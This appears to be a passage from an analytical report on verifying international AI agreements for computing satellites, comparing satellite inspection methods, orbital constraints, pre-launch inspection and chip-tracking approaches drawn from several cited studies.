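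The 90 per cent reliability of Huber's method does not apply to computing hardware. The method works because the material in a warhead responds to the beam in a way that ordinary satellite parts do not, whereas an AI chip is made of much the same materials as the other electronics on board. No known beam or camera can distinguish a rack of AI processors from a rack of communications processors through the side of a satellite. If each inspection had only a 5 per cent chance of recognising undeclared computing, sampling a tenth of the fleet would have a 22 per cent chance of exposing at least one of 50 hidden platforms. Legitimate computers would also cause many false alarms, whereas Huber's method would give about one per 1,000 satellites.

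Unlike a warhead, software can change in minutes, so an owner with notice of an inspection could switch to permitted work until the inspector left. Huber's plan requires advance notice because the target must hold its orbit while the inspector approaches. It also requires the owner's cooperation, since a satellite could easily move away. Cosmos 2612 came close to ICEYE-X36, apparently without consent, but only after months of preparation for that one target.

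The reference platform's orbit would also make inspection harder. Like Cosmos 2612, Huber's inspectors save propellant by changing altitude and waiting for their orbital planes to line up with the next target's. This doesn't work between sun-synchronous orbits, because all their planes turn at the same rate. One group of 61 low sun-synchronous Starlink satellites, scattered over six planes, needed five inspectors. A group of 400 in twelve planes was much easier to inspect, because an inspector could find many targets without changing planes. Large AI constellations might therefore be practical to inspect, while a few isolated platforms would be expensive.

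Huber suggests inspecting such awkward satellites on the ground instead. Referring 67 of the 7,852 satellites to other methods would cut the number of inspectors needed from 69 to 58. Inspection before launch would also help to identify computing, because inspectors could look inside the satellite and count the chips. Governments rejected pre-launch inspection for weapons in the 1960s, partly to protect spy satellites, which flew on 40 per cent of launch attempts in the year before the Outer Space Treaty. Huber puts the share today at 5 per cent. However, an owner hiding a satellite altogether would not submit it for inspection.

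### Orbit and the verification of AI agreements

Researchers studying how governments could verify AI agreements have concentrated on data centres on the ground and are cautious about relying on satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such images only among the "less robust" mechanisms that could supplement stronger ones. It proposes six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

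One goal of Baker and colleagues' framework is to establish that nobody has an undeclared data centre or a large, scattered collection of undeclared chips. The framework makes no separate provision for orbit, but a group of computing satellites would count as a scattered collection. Its concern is with thousands of chips running for months, so under such an agreement a single reference platform would probably be too small to matter and a fleet of 50 large enough.

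Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should track chips instead of searching for data centres. They think a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, because it would draw only about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and hundreds of existing data centres have more capacity than that. Several such clusters could then work together. Their argument does not cover orbit, where a 6 MW cluster would be much harder to hide because it would need about 17,600 square metres of solar array, or two and a half football pitches, all in view of other countries' radars and telescopes.

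Pictures can set a firmer limit on a satellite's power than on a building's, because a satellite has to carry its power source and radiators with it, usually on the outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts can identify substations, generators and cooling towers at large sites, but that power plants may be elsewhere, some equipment is indoors and smaller data centres can occupy ordinary buildings. However, the combination of cooling towers and rows of backup generators helps to identify a building as a data centre, while almost every large satellite has solar arrays and radiators, so their presence doesn't show that a satellite is computing.

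Some of the stronger verification methods could work in orbit if inspectors installed them before launch. Chips could keep a secure record of their work and send it to the ground, and a sealed meter could report how much power they used. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that prove their location by responding to signals from servers around the world, since the delay sets a limit on how far away a chip can be. A chip at an altitude of 600 km would take at least 4 milliseconds to respond to a server directly below. Repeated tests would show that the chip was moving, unless its owner had extracted the secret key that identifies it and was using the key to respond from somewhere else. Inspectors could not visit a satellite to check for tampering, but physical tampering after launch would also be difficult for its owner.

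An undeclared platform would have none of these devices, so exposing it would depend on records and people on the ground. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 factories make the chips, which makes it practical to keep count of them. If 5,000 chips went missing, investigators could use solar array areas measured from photographs to list the satellites with enough power to run that many. The whistleblowers and interviews that Baker and colleagues discuss could then narrow the list, because people have to build the satellites, load the software and use the results.
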